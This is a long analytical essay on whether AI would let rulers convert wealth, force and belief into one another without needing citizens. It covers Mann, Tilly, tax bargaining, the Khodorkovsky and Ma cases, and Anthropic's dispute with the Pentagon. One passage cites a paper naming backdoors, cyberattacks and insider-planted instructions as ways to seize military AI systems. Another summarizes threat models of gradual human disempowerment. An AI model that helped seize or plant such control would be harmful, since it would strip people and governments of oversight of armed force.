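# Whether power stays convertible when AI supplies labor, revenue and force

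## What it means for power to be convertible, and why AI raises the question

The convertibility of power is how readily someone who holds one form of power, such as wealth, can use it to obtain another, such as command of an army. Rulers have long relied on it. They tax people to pay soldiers, send soldiers to collect taxes, and support priests, schools and broadcasters who teach obedience. Ordinary people have also bargained for votes, courts and public services, and in some countries and periods they won them from rulers who wanted their taxes, work and military service. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that these bargains may end. If machines did the work, earned the revenue and supplied the force, a ruler could govern with little help from the people and would have less reason to give them anything in return.

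The sociologist Michael Mann gives a widely used list of the forms of power in his four-volume history, *The Sources of Social Power*. He defines power as the ability to make people do what they would not have done anyway, and traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, as when a congregation gives up part of its income because its pastor asks. Economic power comes from the need to produce and consume, and an employer uses it to get a worker to come in on a Saturday. Military power is organized physical violence, which a soldier at a checkpoint relies on to turn back a driver. Political power, for Mann, is the state's regulation of a territory, as when a homeowner does not build because a town office refuses a permit.

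Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, a summary of Mann's scheme, gives historical reasons for treating military power as separate from state power, though most theorists treat it as a part of state power. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, some armies conquered on their own account, and generals who formally answer to a government can overthrow it. Even with automated weapons, holding office would not guarantee control of armed force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the risks of very rapid AI progress, lists backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions that insiders plant as ways to seize the AI systems that control a military. A foreign enemy, an employee of the company that built the systems, or a politician already in office might do this.

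Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, points out that the four sources are ideal types and that no real institution runs on only one of them. He also separates collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. Workers and employers, for example, need each other to produce anything, but they fight over who gives the orders. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI, which could greatly increase what a society can produce while leaving most of its members with less say over what happens to the output.

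### Energy, money and a hand of cards

The best-known image of convertibility is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's comparison of power to energy. In *Power, a new social analysis*, Russell (1938) held that power is the basic concept of social science, as energy is of physics. Just as energy can change from heat to motion, power can change between forms such as wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and none of these is the source of all the rest. Wealth, for example, can come from conquest or from influence on public opinion, and it can buy either. Russell wanted social scientists to look for the laws of these transformations, and thought that studying one form alone, especially economic power, had led to serious practical errors. Domhoff also compares power to energy when explaining why Mann gives no single source ultimate primacy.

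Russell did not find the laws, and Peter Stone, introducing Orwell's *Review of Russell's Power*, remarks that few people would say he fulfilled his ambition. The comparison with energy also has a weakness. Physicists measure heat and motion in the same unit, and the total stays constant when one turns into the other. Nobody has a unit for adding military power to religious power, and power can be lost in conversion, as when a government spends its treasury on a war and loses.

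The political scientist David Baldwin pressed a related objection in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), a few years after the American defeat in Vietnam. He argued that a resource gives power only over certain people (its domain) and only with respect to certain things they might do (its scope). A common explanation of the defeat was that the United States had the means to win but lacked the will or the skill to use them. Baldwin suggested instead that the losing side "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." The owner of an oil field can convert it into a factory without much trouble, but the owner of a nuclear deterrent cannot convert it into leadership of the Third World. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. Baldwin grants that some resources are useful in more situations than others, and puts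 money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top. But he holds that no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money is within an economy.

Scholars of international relations call this property fungibility and have debated it at length. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010), a set of encyclopedia entries, recounts Raymond Aron's observation that money is both a means of exchange and a standard of value, while politics has nothing that fills both roles. Robert Art replied that statesmen do form a rough sense of one another's strength. Guzzini answers that such estimates work only while the parties accept them, so the value of a resource depends on a shared convention. What a resource can obtain also depends on what the other person cares about. In Guzzini's example, a sentry who points a gun at an intruder has no power over him if the intruder wants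 to die.

Under Baldwin's objection, Russell's transformations remain possible, but each is conditional. The objection also suggests why AI might matter, though Baldwin was not writing about machines. Much of the difficulty in converting power comes from needing other people's cooperation. A rich man who wants an army must find soldiers willing to fight for him, and a general who wants revenue must find clerks to assess it. A ruler with AI systems able to keep accounts, watch a city, write propaganda and fly weapons could switch the same computers between these tasks. Those computers would be closer to money, in how easily they could be put to different uses, than anything on Baldwin's list. Power would still be limited by domain, since an automated army might clear a square of protesters without persuading anyone that the ruler had the right to clear it.

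### Two kinds of exchange

Discussions of convertible power often conflate two kinds of exchange. In the first, a ruler or an elite turns one form of power into another. Medieval European merchants did this when they lent states the money for larger armies. According to Domhoff, they wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, and they had an interest in wars that would open new markets. In the second, people with no office, army or fortune turn what they contribute into rights, as when a king's subjects give him a tax only after he grants them an assembly.

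Technology can change the terms of either exchange because it changes whom the powerful need. Feudal lords in armor could dominate peasants with their own weapons, without a state's help. Then disciplined infantry with spears beat mounted nobles in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, and the nobility turned to the state for standing armies of foot soldiers to protect its lands. Artillery that could destroy castles also pushed nobles to rely on the state. According to Domhoff, only states with large armies could survive after that, and a state could afford such an army only if it had won the loyalty of lords and merchants.

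Leverage is the ability to win concessions from a ruler by withholding something the ruler needs. Ordinary people have leverage when the ruler needs what they contribute, they can withhold it, and they can act together.

As Baldwin notes, oil and uranium were not power resources until somebody had a use for them. The same is true of human labor, and the need for it is a matter of degree. If a general strike would cost a government ten billion dollars and meeting the strikers' demands would cost three, the government has a reason to settle. If machines keep enough of the economy running that the strike costs only two billion, the government does better to wait it out, even though most of the strikers had jobs before the strike and will return to them afterward. So leverage can disappear well before human work does. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on what gives citizens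 a hold over the powerful, makes the same point about strikes without the numbers. It also concedes that autonomous forces would still require supply chains, maintenance and organization, and that a small group of technicians on whom such forces depended might have a great deal of leverage.

A ruler's need for people gives them no power if they cannot withhold what the ruler wants. Slave owners needed their slaves, and Uruk, the first known state, seems to have needed its laborers too. The most common objects found around the city are small bowls, and Garfinkel (2021) reports in *Is democracy a fad?* that many archaeologists suspect they were used to ration grain to forced laborers.

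People's leverage over a state also depends on acting together, because the state can take one tax resister to court but faces a crisis if a million people refuse to pay. Domhoff, following Mann, observes that classes without property have usually found it very hard to organize over a large area, and that class conflict was important only in certain periods, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era. AI could leave a state with less to fear from its workers even if it needed them as much as ever. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose their influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that a state with sufficiently advanced systems might predict and shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government.

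The two exchanges can change independently. In a world of automated force, money might buy coercion more easily than ever, which would make power highly convertible for anyone who already had it. That would not show whether a nurse or a bus driver could still turn work into political influence. Not everyone who is powerful now would necessarily gain, either. Dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they would no longer need one if AI that followed their commands performed the key functions of the state. Ministers, police chiefs and colonels would then lose the leverage they have had, along with the rest of the population.

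### The argument about AI

Garfinkel's essay and the chapter on states in *Gradual Disempowerment* contain much the same argument, which is that states serve people partly because they need them, and will stop once AI removes that need. The full argument has five premises.

1. States serve the people they rule partly because they depend on those people for taxes, work, soldiers and everyday compliance. (A historical claim.)
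2. This dependence grew with industry and mass armies, and its growth helps to explain why so many rulers conceded political rights in the past two centuries. (A historical claim.)
3. AI will become able to do most of what states now need people for, and do it more cheaply. (A forecast.)
4. Governments and companies will in fact put AI in people's place. (A forecast.)
5. Once they have done so, nothing else will make states serve people to the same degree. (A forecast that leans on historical comparison.)

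Garfinkel takes the second premise from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their model, elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will do. Full automation would make revolt less threatening, because machines could suppress protests and refusing to work or serve in the army would put no pressure on anybody. It would also give elites more to lose from voters. People would live on welfare payments or investments, wealth would have no visible connection to merit, and dividing it up would do little damage to production. Demands for radical redistribution might therefore become more common while elites became better able to ignore them.

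Garfinkel's second argument does not depend on AI. Dictatorship was the standard form of government for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for about two hundred, and trends of that length often reverse. The democracies of ancient Greece, for example, lasted a few centuries. But Garfinkel also lists trends that have not reversed, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states, and we cannot tell which group democracy belongs to from how long it has lasted. The case therefore rests mostly on the theory about dependence. Garfinkel would bet against democracy but cautions that theories of why it spread are very hard to confirm.

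Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state in line with their interests. One is explicit, chiefly voting. The other is implicit and comes from the state's reliance on human beings at every level, and they suspect that it may matter more. They trace this implicit influence through taxation, security and law. A government that depends on taxes from a skilled population has to maintain that population's skills, but would not have to if it taxed AI profits instead. A government with human police and soldiers cannot do too much harm to the families they come from, and its officers may refuse orders. Laws that people write, interpret and enforce remain subject to human judgment, whereas laws that AI systems draft and apply might become too complex for citizens to use. Garfinkel imagines elites who keep control and stop sharing it. Kulveit and colleagues allow for that,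 but they also describe politicians who depend so heavily on AI advice that they too lose control of the important decisions.

Testing the historical premises means asking what rulers needed when they granted rights, and whether rulers who needed less granted less. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a recent review of this literature, found three reasons why sharing power might have suited those who held it. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, wars required large numbers of willing recruits, and industry needed educated workers. The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Richer countries do tend to be democracies, but the correlation does not settle which caused the other. Schooling would have benefited factory owners only after decades, and each owner only slightly, so it is a doubtful motive for sharing power. Fear of an armed population also explains little,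 since gun ownership and democracy barely correlate. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to help bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi.

The review's design also favors the argument, because it concentrates on transitions that rulers initiated or assisted and largely leaves out other influences, such as democratic neighbors or earlier experience of pluralism. This evidence can show that dependence was one reason for reform, but not how important it was. Mann's work suggests another limit, which even a better review would not remove. States have influenced one another for thousands of years, so history contains far fewer independent cases than countries.

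Judging the forecasts requires different evidence, on what AI systems can do, what they cost, and how widely employers, armies and tax offices have adopted them. One long-run indicator is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent in the United States and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. A lasting fall would suggest that the economy's need for workers was shrinking. The same paper argues that governments would adopt AI once they could because of military and economic competition between states, the lower cost of automated administration, and the appeal of staff who build no power base of their own. That last advantage exists only if the government actually controls its AI.

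As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can do many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day or longer. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Developers' methods for controlling them remain imperfect. Economies still run mainly on human work, and people staff the armies, police forces and tax offices of every state. The full replacement of workers and soldiers is an assumption of the argument and has not happened anywhere.

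The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has ever observed a state that could do without human participation, as Kulveit and colleagues stress. The closest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, and even those need human officials and soldiers. The argument also has a logical gap, because the first premise says only that states serve people *partly* because they need them. If that need is one of several things that sustain the service, removing it weakens the service but does not necessarily end it. The outcome then depends on how well elections, courts, rivalry among the powerful and beliefs about who deserves obedience can sustain the service without it.

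Kulveit and colleagues expect these supports to weaken as well, because pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, but they do not predict a single outcome. In the milder case they describe, people live under an efficient and even benevolent government, with less crime and better public services, and still vote in elections that decide less and less. In the harsher case, the state treats its population as an inconvenience to manage, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

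## How rulers turn money, force and belief into one another

A ruler who wants to turn money into soldiers has to go through recruiters, paymasters and officers. These people charge for their work, steal some of the money they handle, and occasionally take control of the army themselves. Tax collectors, bishops and television owners are the intermediaries in other conversions between money, force and belief. Each intermediary's take reduces what the ruler gets, and the losses multiply when a conversion goes through several of them. Suppose a king's collectors keep 30 of every 100 coins they take from the villages, and his captains keep a fifth of the army's pay. The king gets 56 coins' worth of soldiers (100 × 0.7 × 0.8) for every 100 coins his subjects hand over.

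### The middlemen

The quickest way to turn money into force was to hire somebody who could raise an army on credit. In 1625 the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II, who was short of money, let the Bohemian nobleman Albrecht von Wallenstein raise an army largely at Wallenstein's expense. Wallenstein recovered the cost by making the districts his troops occupied pay for them. By 1634 he was negotiating with the emperor's enemies on his own account, and officers loyal to Ferdinand murdered him. Captains in early modern armies also routinely cheated on a smaller scale by drawing pay for men who had died or never existed, and the Afghan government that fell in 2021 was still paying for such ghost soldiers. A standing army under salaried officers reduces these losses, but the ruler has to pay it in peacetime too, and its troops are close enough to the palace to seize power. In AD 193 the Praetorian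 Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, killed the emperor and auctioned the throne.

Turning force into money is hard because soldiers can frighten people into paying but are bad at working out who owes what. The French crown solved this by leasing its indirect taxes to a private company, the General Farm. The company's financiers paid the king a fixed sum and kept whatever they collected above it, so he gave up the surplus in exchange for predictable income. He also shared in people's hatred of the collectors. In 1794 the revolutionary government guillotined more than two dozen of the tax farmers, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

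Rulers also pay for belief by supporting clergy, schools and newspapers. The prices are unusually well documented in Peru, where the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of the bribes he paid to judges, politicians and the owners of television channels in the 1990s. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that he paid a channel owner about a hundred times what he paid a judge or a politician. He did not bribe one small cable channel, which in September 2000 broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell within months.

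Rulers can also turn belief back into money, and middlemen again take a share. Albrecht of Brandenburg had borrowed from the Fugger bank to pay the fees for becoming archbishop of Mainz. Pope Leo X let him repay the loan by selling indulgences, which were supposed to shorten punishment for sins. Half the proceeds went to the bank and half to Rome. The sale damaged the belief it depended on. Martin Luther protested against it in 1517, and his protest eventually led much of Germany to leave the Church.

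When belief holds, though, it is the cheapest way for a ruler to get revenue and soldiers. Political scientists use the term quasi-voluntary compliance for paying or serving willingly so long as the ruler keeps the bargain and other people also do their part. The ruler then has to pursue only the minority who refuse. Britain got more than two million volunteers for the First World War before it introduced conscription in 1916, more men than any treasury could have recruited by paying them enough to offset the danger.

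### Tilly's cycle of war and taxation

The sociologist Charles Tilly described a cycle in which rulers used money to raise armies and armies to raise money. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he distinguished four things that European rulers did with armed men. They fought foreign rivals, crushed rivals at home, protected their supporters from those supporters' enemies, and extracted the means to do the other three. A lord needed taxes to fight, and to collect them he needed assessors, courts and records. He also had to disarm local nobles who wanted the same revenue. Those offices let him raise more money, field a larger army and conquer more land to tax, and his neighbors had to keep up or lose their own land. In Tilly's view, few of these rulers set out to build a state, which was a by-product of their efforts to win wars. He compared the arrangement to a protection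 racket because rulers often charged their subjects for safety from dangers the rulers had created.

*War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) explains why the cost of fighting rose from the fourteenth century. By some calculations, equipping one knight with a horse and armor took roughly the labor of 500 commoners. A foot soldier was far cheaper, but infantry needed large numbers to win, so the total cost rose. Feudal vassals normally served for only forty days a year, and the new style of war required paid troops. By the end of the Hundred Years War, France was moving toward a standing army. Siege guns then forced rulers to pay for much more elaborate fortifications. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, many of the leading powers were always fighting or ready to fight.

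Spruyt agrees that early states spent most of their revenue on war, but doubts that war explains as much as Tilly claimed. One reason is that Norman and French royal administration was already working well in the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology. The protection story also leaves it unclear why kings prevailed over other lords. Kings were weak, so if subjects did not care who protected them, many warlords should have been able to make themselves king. This seldom happened, and dynasties lasted a long time. To reply that kings were already stronger than other lords would assume what needs explaining.

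Tilly's later work tried to explain why states differed. In his account, rulers whose lands had rich towns had to bargain with them, while rulers without such towns relied on coercion. Spruyt accepts that towns could win terms from rulers but denies that rulers without them had to rely on coercion. Where labor was plentiful, such a ruler might in principle have allied with the peasants against the landowners.

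Other scholars emphasize trade. Merchants wanted standard weights, sound coinage and written law. Kings who hoped to tax a richer country wanted the same things, so the two had a reason to ally against feudal lords. Still others stress ideas, arguing that people had to start seeing themselves as individuals who could make a contract with a ruler before they could make one.

The objection about dynasties matters most for convertibility. A warlord with more men than the king still lacked something, most likely legitimacy, the belief that a ruler is entitled to be obeyed. Spruyt notes that a government can monopolize violence only if people consider it at least partly legitimate. If so, rulers could convert money and force into each other as smoothly as Tilly described only if they already had legitimacy, which neither money nor force could produce quickly.

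### When conquest pays

Tilly's cycle depends on conquered land yielding more than it costs to hold. That is plausible for wheat fields but less obviously true of factories that need skilled and cooperative staff. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman tested whether it holds for industrial societies, using cases including the German occupation of Western Europe in the Second World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe.

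Liberman found that ruthless conquerors could extract wealth from industrial economies. Germany took a great deal from occupied France and its neighbors with few troops, because local officials, police and businesses mostly kept working. It charged the defeated governments for their own occupation and bought goods on accounts it never settled. Modern economies are vulnerable in ways that peasant ones are not, because they produce far more than their people need to survive, they depend on a few railways, banks and ministries that an occupier can control, and their people have jobs and savings to lose.

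The other cases show the conditions under which force can be turned into money. In the Ruhr, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate while the German government printed money to support them, and the French got little until Germany abandoned the resistance in autumn 1923. France was less willing than Nazi Germany to shoot people. The Soviet Union at first took machinery and reparations out of Eastern Europe, but its gains shrank as the economies it controlled stagnated, and it later supplied its allies with cheap fuel.

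Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, objected in 1999 that production has changed since Liberman's cases. A conqueror who captures one plant in a supply chain spread over a dozen countries may find it useless without the others. Wartime plunder is also weak evidence of how long an occupied economy will keep producing wealth for its conqueror, and even a profitable occupation may not cover the cost of the war.

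Nearly all of Liberman's evidence concerns whether people would work for a conqueror. In an automated economy, a data center would have no miners who could strike, but defenders could still wipe its software or cut its power, and foreign suppliers could withhold spare parts. Conquest might then be more profitable than ever if the occupier captured the machines intact, but yield almost nothing otherwise.

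### Owners who could not turn wealth into power

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos and funded opposition parties, was probably the richest man in Russia. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. The tax authorities billed Yukos for more than it could pay, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which state-owned Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

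Khodorkovsky had managed this exchange in the other direction in 1995, when a nearly bankrupt Russian government borrowed from a group of bankers and let them take over state companies in return. That was how he acquired Yukos. The government needed his money then, but by 2003 oil revenue had recovered and it no longer did. The president had also changed, so the case does not isolate the effect of need, but it fits the idea of leverage well.

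On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, who had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled the payments and lending company Ant Group, complained in a speech in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Regulators made Ant reorganize under closer supervision, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of it. His wealth consisted largely of licenses and legal title, and the state could change the terms of both.

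The AI company Anthropic ran into a similar limit in the United States, though with much more legal protection. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible.

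Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation under two different laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

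Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company due process. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running inside a national security system, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably, rejected the claim of retaliation, and took seriously the danger that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. Lin treated opacity as common to all suppliers, but Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US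 Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing had suggested that unpredictable technology from a vendor the government did not trust was reason enough for the designation.

One designation is therefore void and the other stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

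Anthropic had tried to turn its position as a supplier into a say over how the military uses force. But its restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its model. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government did not get what it demanded either. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and in August officials were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. Neither Khodorkovsky nor Ma had a domestic court that would rule against the government.

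### Computing power as a common input

The Pentagon's contract allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations, while other customers could use the same family of models for office work. The same computers could also generate propaganda, so chips and models together are inputs to production, force and persuasion alike.

Before computing power, human labor was the input that rulers could put to many uses. The same young man could harvest wheat, carry a pike or copy letters. But a king could not stockpile labor, and the men who supplied it had families and opinions and could run away. Computing power can do many of the same things, and somebody else can own it.

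AI could therefore make power more convertible for whoever controls the computers. In the example of the king, machines that assessed taxes and ran the army's payroll might save most of the 44 coins that his collectors and captains took. That money was waste to the king, but his collectors and captains lived on it, and he had a reason to keep them content because he relied on them. Everyone else's power would become less convertible. A clerk's work would bring less influence if software did it for a fraction of the price. A dissident who wanted to start a newspaper with AI staff would have to rent the AI from a company that could refuse, either by its own choice or on government orders.

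A ruler who did not own the computers would still have middlemen, but they would be a handful of AI companies and their engineers instead of thousands of captains and clerks. Fewer middlemen may skim less, but each would be harder to replace, as Wallenstein was for Ferdinand.

Other inputs are harder to repurpose than software. A government can reassign chips in an afternoon, but it needs years to build power stations and transmission lines, and it cannot move a data center to wherever electricity is plentiful. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A ruler cut off from these suppliers could keep using the chips he had, while rivals bought better ones.

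Weapons also need explosives, motors and batteries, which a data center can help to design but cannot make. The United States had the world's largest car industry when it entered the Second World War, but Ford's Willow Run plant did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. A drone also cannot rely entirely on remote computers, because an enemy can jam the radio link. It has to carry its own processor, which someone must build in advance.

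Even where switching is technically easy, a ruler who moved all the chips from commerce to surveillance would lose the income that paid for their electricity. Where courts protect legal title, a government may also have to buy, regulate or sue for computing power that a company owns. The Yukos case shows that title gives a company little protection against a government that controls the courts, and such a government would gain the most from computers that can be switched between uses. The legal obstacle therefore exists only for rulers who are already under some restraint, while physical shortages would slow all of them.

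### Whether the economy, culture and the state would make each other worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state could spread people's loss of influence just as well as help them reverse it. If companies stopped needing workers, for example, voters could tax the companies. But influence can also pass between these parts of society in ways that don't benefit people. The tobacco industry used its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. A company that gains by replacing workers could likewise fund lobbying and advertising that made replacement easier, and spend the resulting profits on more of both.

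Tobacco is an awkward example, though, because governments in many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell. The correction took decades and relied on doctors, voters and juries who still had influence. The fact that these connections can either help or harm people shows only that a correction isn't guaranteed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that matters would get worse also depends on their claim that incentives push in the same direction everywhere. AI companies resist regulation to protect their profits, states compete to develop AI, and some people are already trying to reduce the stigma against intimate relationships with AI systems, all of which can happen without a plot by machines or people.

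We still cannot infer from shared incentives how far the process would go. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy on some scale, each point lost there reduces their influence over the state by half a point, and each point lost over the state reduces their influence over the economy by another half a point. The economic loss grows from 10 to 12.5, then to 13.1, and levels off at about 13.3. Mutual reinforcement makes the loss larger in this case, but not total. The loss would grow without leveling off only if each point lost in the economy led, through the state, to a further economic loss of at least one point. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loop without estimating its strength, so their argument supports the direction of the change better than its extent.

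Their argument about shifted burdens is more specific. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone. People would keep their income, but they would depend on the state for food and rent, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The economic problem would become a political one, when the state had less reason to listen to them. The same could happen with culture. A government that protected its citizens from manipulation by AI would gain power over what they read and hear, and one that gave voters more say would be more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions.

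Living on state payments does not by itself make people powerless while elections decide who governs. Many retirees in rich democracies live mainly on state pensions, and politicians are still afraid to cut those pensions because retirees vote. But this is only partial evidence, because today's retirees also have working children who pay for the system and expect to draw on it, and no country has had a whole population of pensioners.

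Giving people shares in AI companies instead of an allowance would not fully solve the problem either, because owners depend on the state to enforce their claims just as recipients depend on it to send the money. Khodorkovsky's shares did not protect him from the state. A government would, however, have to confiscate shares, while it could simply let an allowance lapse. This dependence is not a good reason to refuse redistribution. Without redistribution, people who had no work or income would have even less money to organize, publish or hire a lawyer, and the state would not need them any more than before.

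## Taxes and representation

For the past few centuries most states have depended on their people for revenue, and many historians and political scientists think parliaments owe much of their power to this. A ruler needs revenue, but taxpayers can hide what they own, move it or refuse to hand it over, and pursuing them is expensive. The ruler therefore gives them a say in how much to collect and how to spend it, and they pay with less resistance. Scholars call this exchange tax bargaining.

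### The tax state

Joseph Schumpeter's *The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918) is the classic account of how rulers came to need their subjects' money. Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, wanted to know whether Western economies could survive the cost of the First World War, so he studied how states first came to depend on taxes. In the late Middle Ages, a German or Austrian prince paid his expenses mostly from his own farms, forests and mines, along with tolls and fees. Hired soldiers cost far more than this income could cover, so princes went into debt and then asked for help from the estates, which were assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen.

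A prince had no general right to this money, and he was responsible for his own debts. So he argued that some dangers, such as war with the Ottoman Turks, threatened everybody. The estates agreed and granted taxes, usually with conditions, and often ran the collection themselves. Schumpeter thought the modern state began when the estates admitted that some expenses were common to all. He also thought a tax state could raise only so much, because it depends on wealth that other people produce for their own reasons. If it raises a tax too far, they produce less, buy less or cheat more, until a higher rate brings in less money.

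The political scientist Margaret Levi tried to explain why people pay the taxes an assembly has approved. Her book *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) assumes that rulers take as much as they can, given their bargaining power, the cost of collection and how far ahead they look. Collecting by force alone would require inspectors everywhere, so rulers depend on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but can be punished if they don't. This lasts only while people trust both the ruler and their neighbors to do their part, so punishing evaders also reassures everyone else. In Levi's example of a breakdown, Australian wage earners became less willing to pay once they learned how easily the rich were avoiding tax.

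An assembly can support both kinds of trust, since its members can inspect the ruler's accounts and see that other districts have accepted the same tax. But some taxpayers can refuse more easily than others. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled a government that needs revenue and can defer to taxpayers' policy preferences to make them more willing to pay. The more mobile the taxpayers' assets, the better the bargain they can get. A merchant who can ship his silver to another port therefore has more leverage than a farmer, who cannot move his land. Bates and Lien were inspired by the rise of European parliaments, but they thought the model also explained the limits of democracy, because in it particular groups of owners gain control over policy, rather than the public at large.

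### An illustration with invented numbers

Let R be a ruler's revenue, t the tax rate, B the wealth he can tax and e how strongly people respond to a higher rate by evading it. Suppose that

R = tB(1 − et).

The share of wealth that people hide is et, so it grows with the tax rate t. The ruler's revenue peaks at B/(4e), when t = 1/(2e). The table shows his revenue when B is 100, first with strong evasion and then after a concession, such as a seat in an assembly, has halved e.

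| Tax rate | Revenue when e = 2 | Revenue when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | 10.5 | 12.75 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 40% | 8 | 24 |
| 50% | 0 | 25 |

The concession doubles the most the ruler can raise, from 12.5 to 25, but it may not leave the taxpayers better off in money. If they use their new seats to cut the rate from 25 to 15 percent, he still collects 12.75, slightly more than his previous maximum. Any bargain that raises his revenue also raises the total they pay, so their gain has to come from something else, such as a say in how he spends the money or no longer having to bury coins and drive cattle over the border.

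The same equation shows why mobile wealth brings more influence. Suppose custom fixes the rate at 25 percent, and that merchants (e = 2) and farmers (e = 0.1) each own 100. The ruler gets 12.5 from the merchants and about 24.4 from the farmers. If neither group evaded, each would pay 25. So the ruler can gain 12.5 by pleasing the merchants but only about 0.6 by pleasing the farmers, although the farmers already pay almost twice as much.

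Real tax systems are more complicated, but revenue does peak at some tax rate. In *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel randomly assigned different property-tax bills to 38,028 owners in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Cutting the normal rate by about a third would have maximized revenue, because more owners would have paid.

### England before and after 1688

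Charles I of England dissolved Parliament in 1629 and ruled without one for eleven years. To pay for his navy, he extended ship money, an old levy on coastal areas, to the whole country without Parliament's consent. Most people paid at first, but by 1639 refusals had nearly destroyed the tax. When Charles then needed an army against the Scots, he had to call Parliament again to ask for money. His son Charles II found it easier to take money unfairly from lenders than from taxpayers, and in 1672 he stopped repaying much of what he owed to London's bankers.

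In 1688 William of Orange invaded, and James II fled. Parliament made William and his wife Mary joint monarchs but kept him short of permanent revenue, so he had to keep summoning it. It has met every year since 1689. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this made the government's promises believable, because a king who cheated his creditors or seized property could expect Parliament to withhold his money. Tax revenue roughly doubled during the war with France that followed, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast described an exchange in which taxpayers supplied enough revenue in return for a greater say in government.

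The war makes it hard to tell how much of the increase was due to Parliament, since any government fighting France would have tried to tax and borrow more. The political scientist David Stasavage raised another difficulty in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003). A parliament protects lenders only if people who care about lenders control it. The Whig party included many of the state's creditors, while the Tories drew more on landowners, whose taxes helped to pay the interest. Stasavage found that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs were in power, even though the constitution was the same under both parties.

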